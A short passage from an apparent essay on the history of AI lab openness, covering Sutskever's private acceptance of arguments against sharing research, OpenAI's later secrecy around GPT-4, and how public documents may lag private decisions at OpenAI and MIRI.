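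Sutskever was responding to a particular critic's argument and largely accepted its conclusion, three weeks after OpenAI had made its promise. No document this direct is known for any of the Singularity Institute's reforms. But he may have held this view before he read the post. He also wrote that sharing everything was still the right strategy for now because it helped with recruitment, so OpenAI kept promoting openness publicly for two years after its leaders had privately decided that it was temporary. MIRI's private discussions may likewise have gone well beyond its announcements, so public documents alone may not show when it changed.

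Critics had pushed OpenAI to be less open, and commercial interest later pushed it much further in that direction. It began raising money from investors in 2019. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, design or training data, and it cited competition as well as safety as reasons. Bostrom had wanted a careful developer to keep a lead so that it could slow down, but OpenAI kept its methods secret while racing several other companies.
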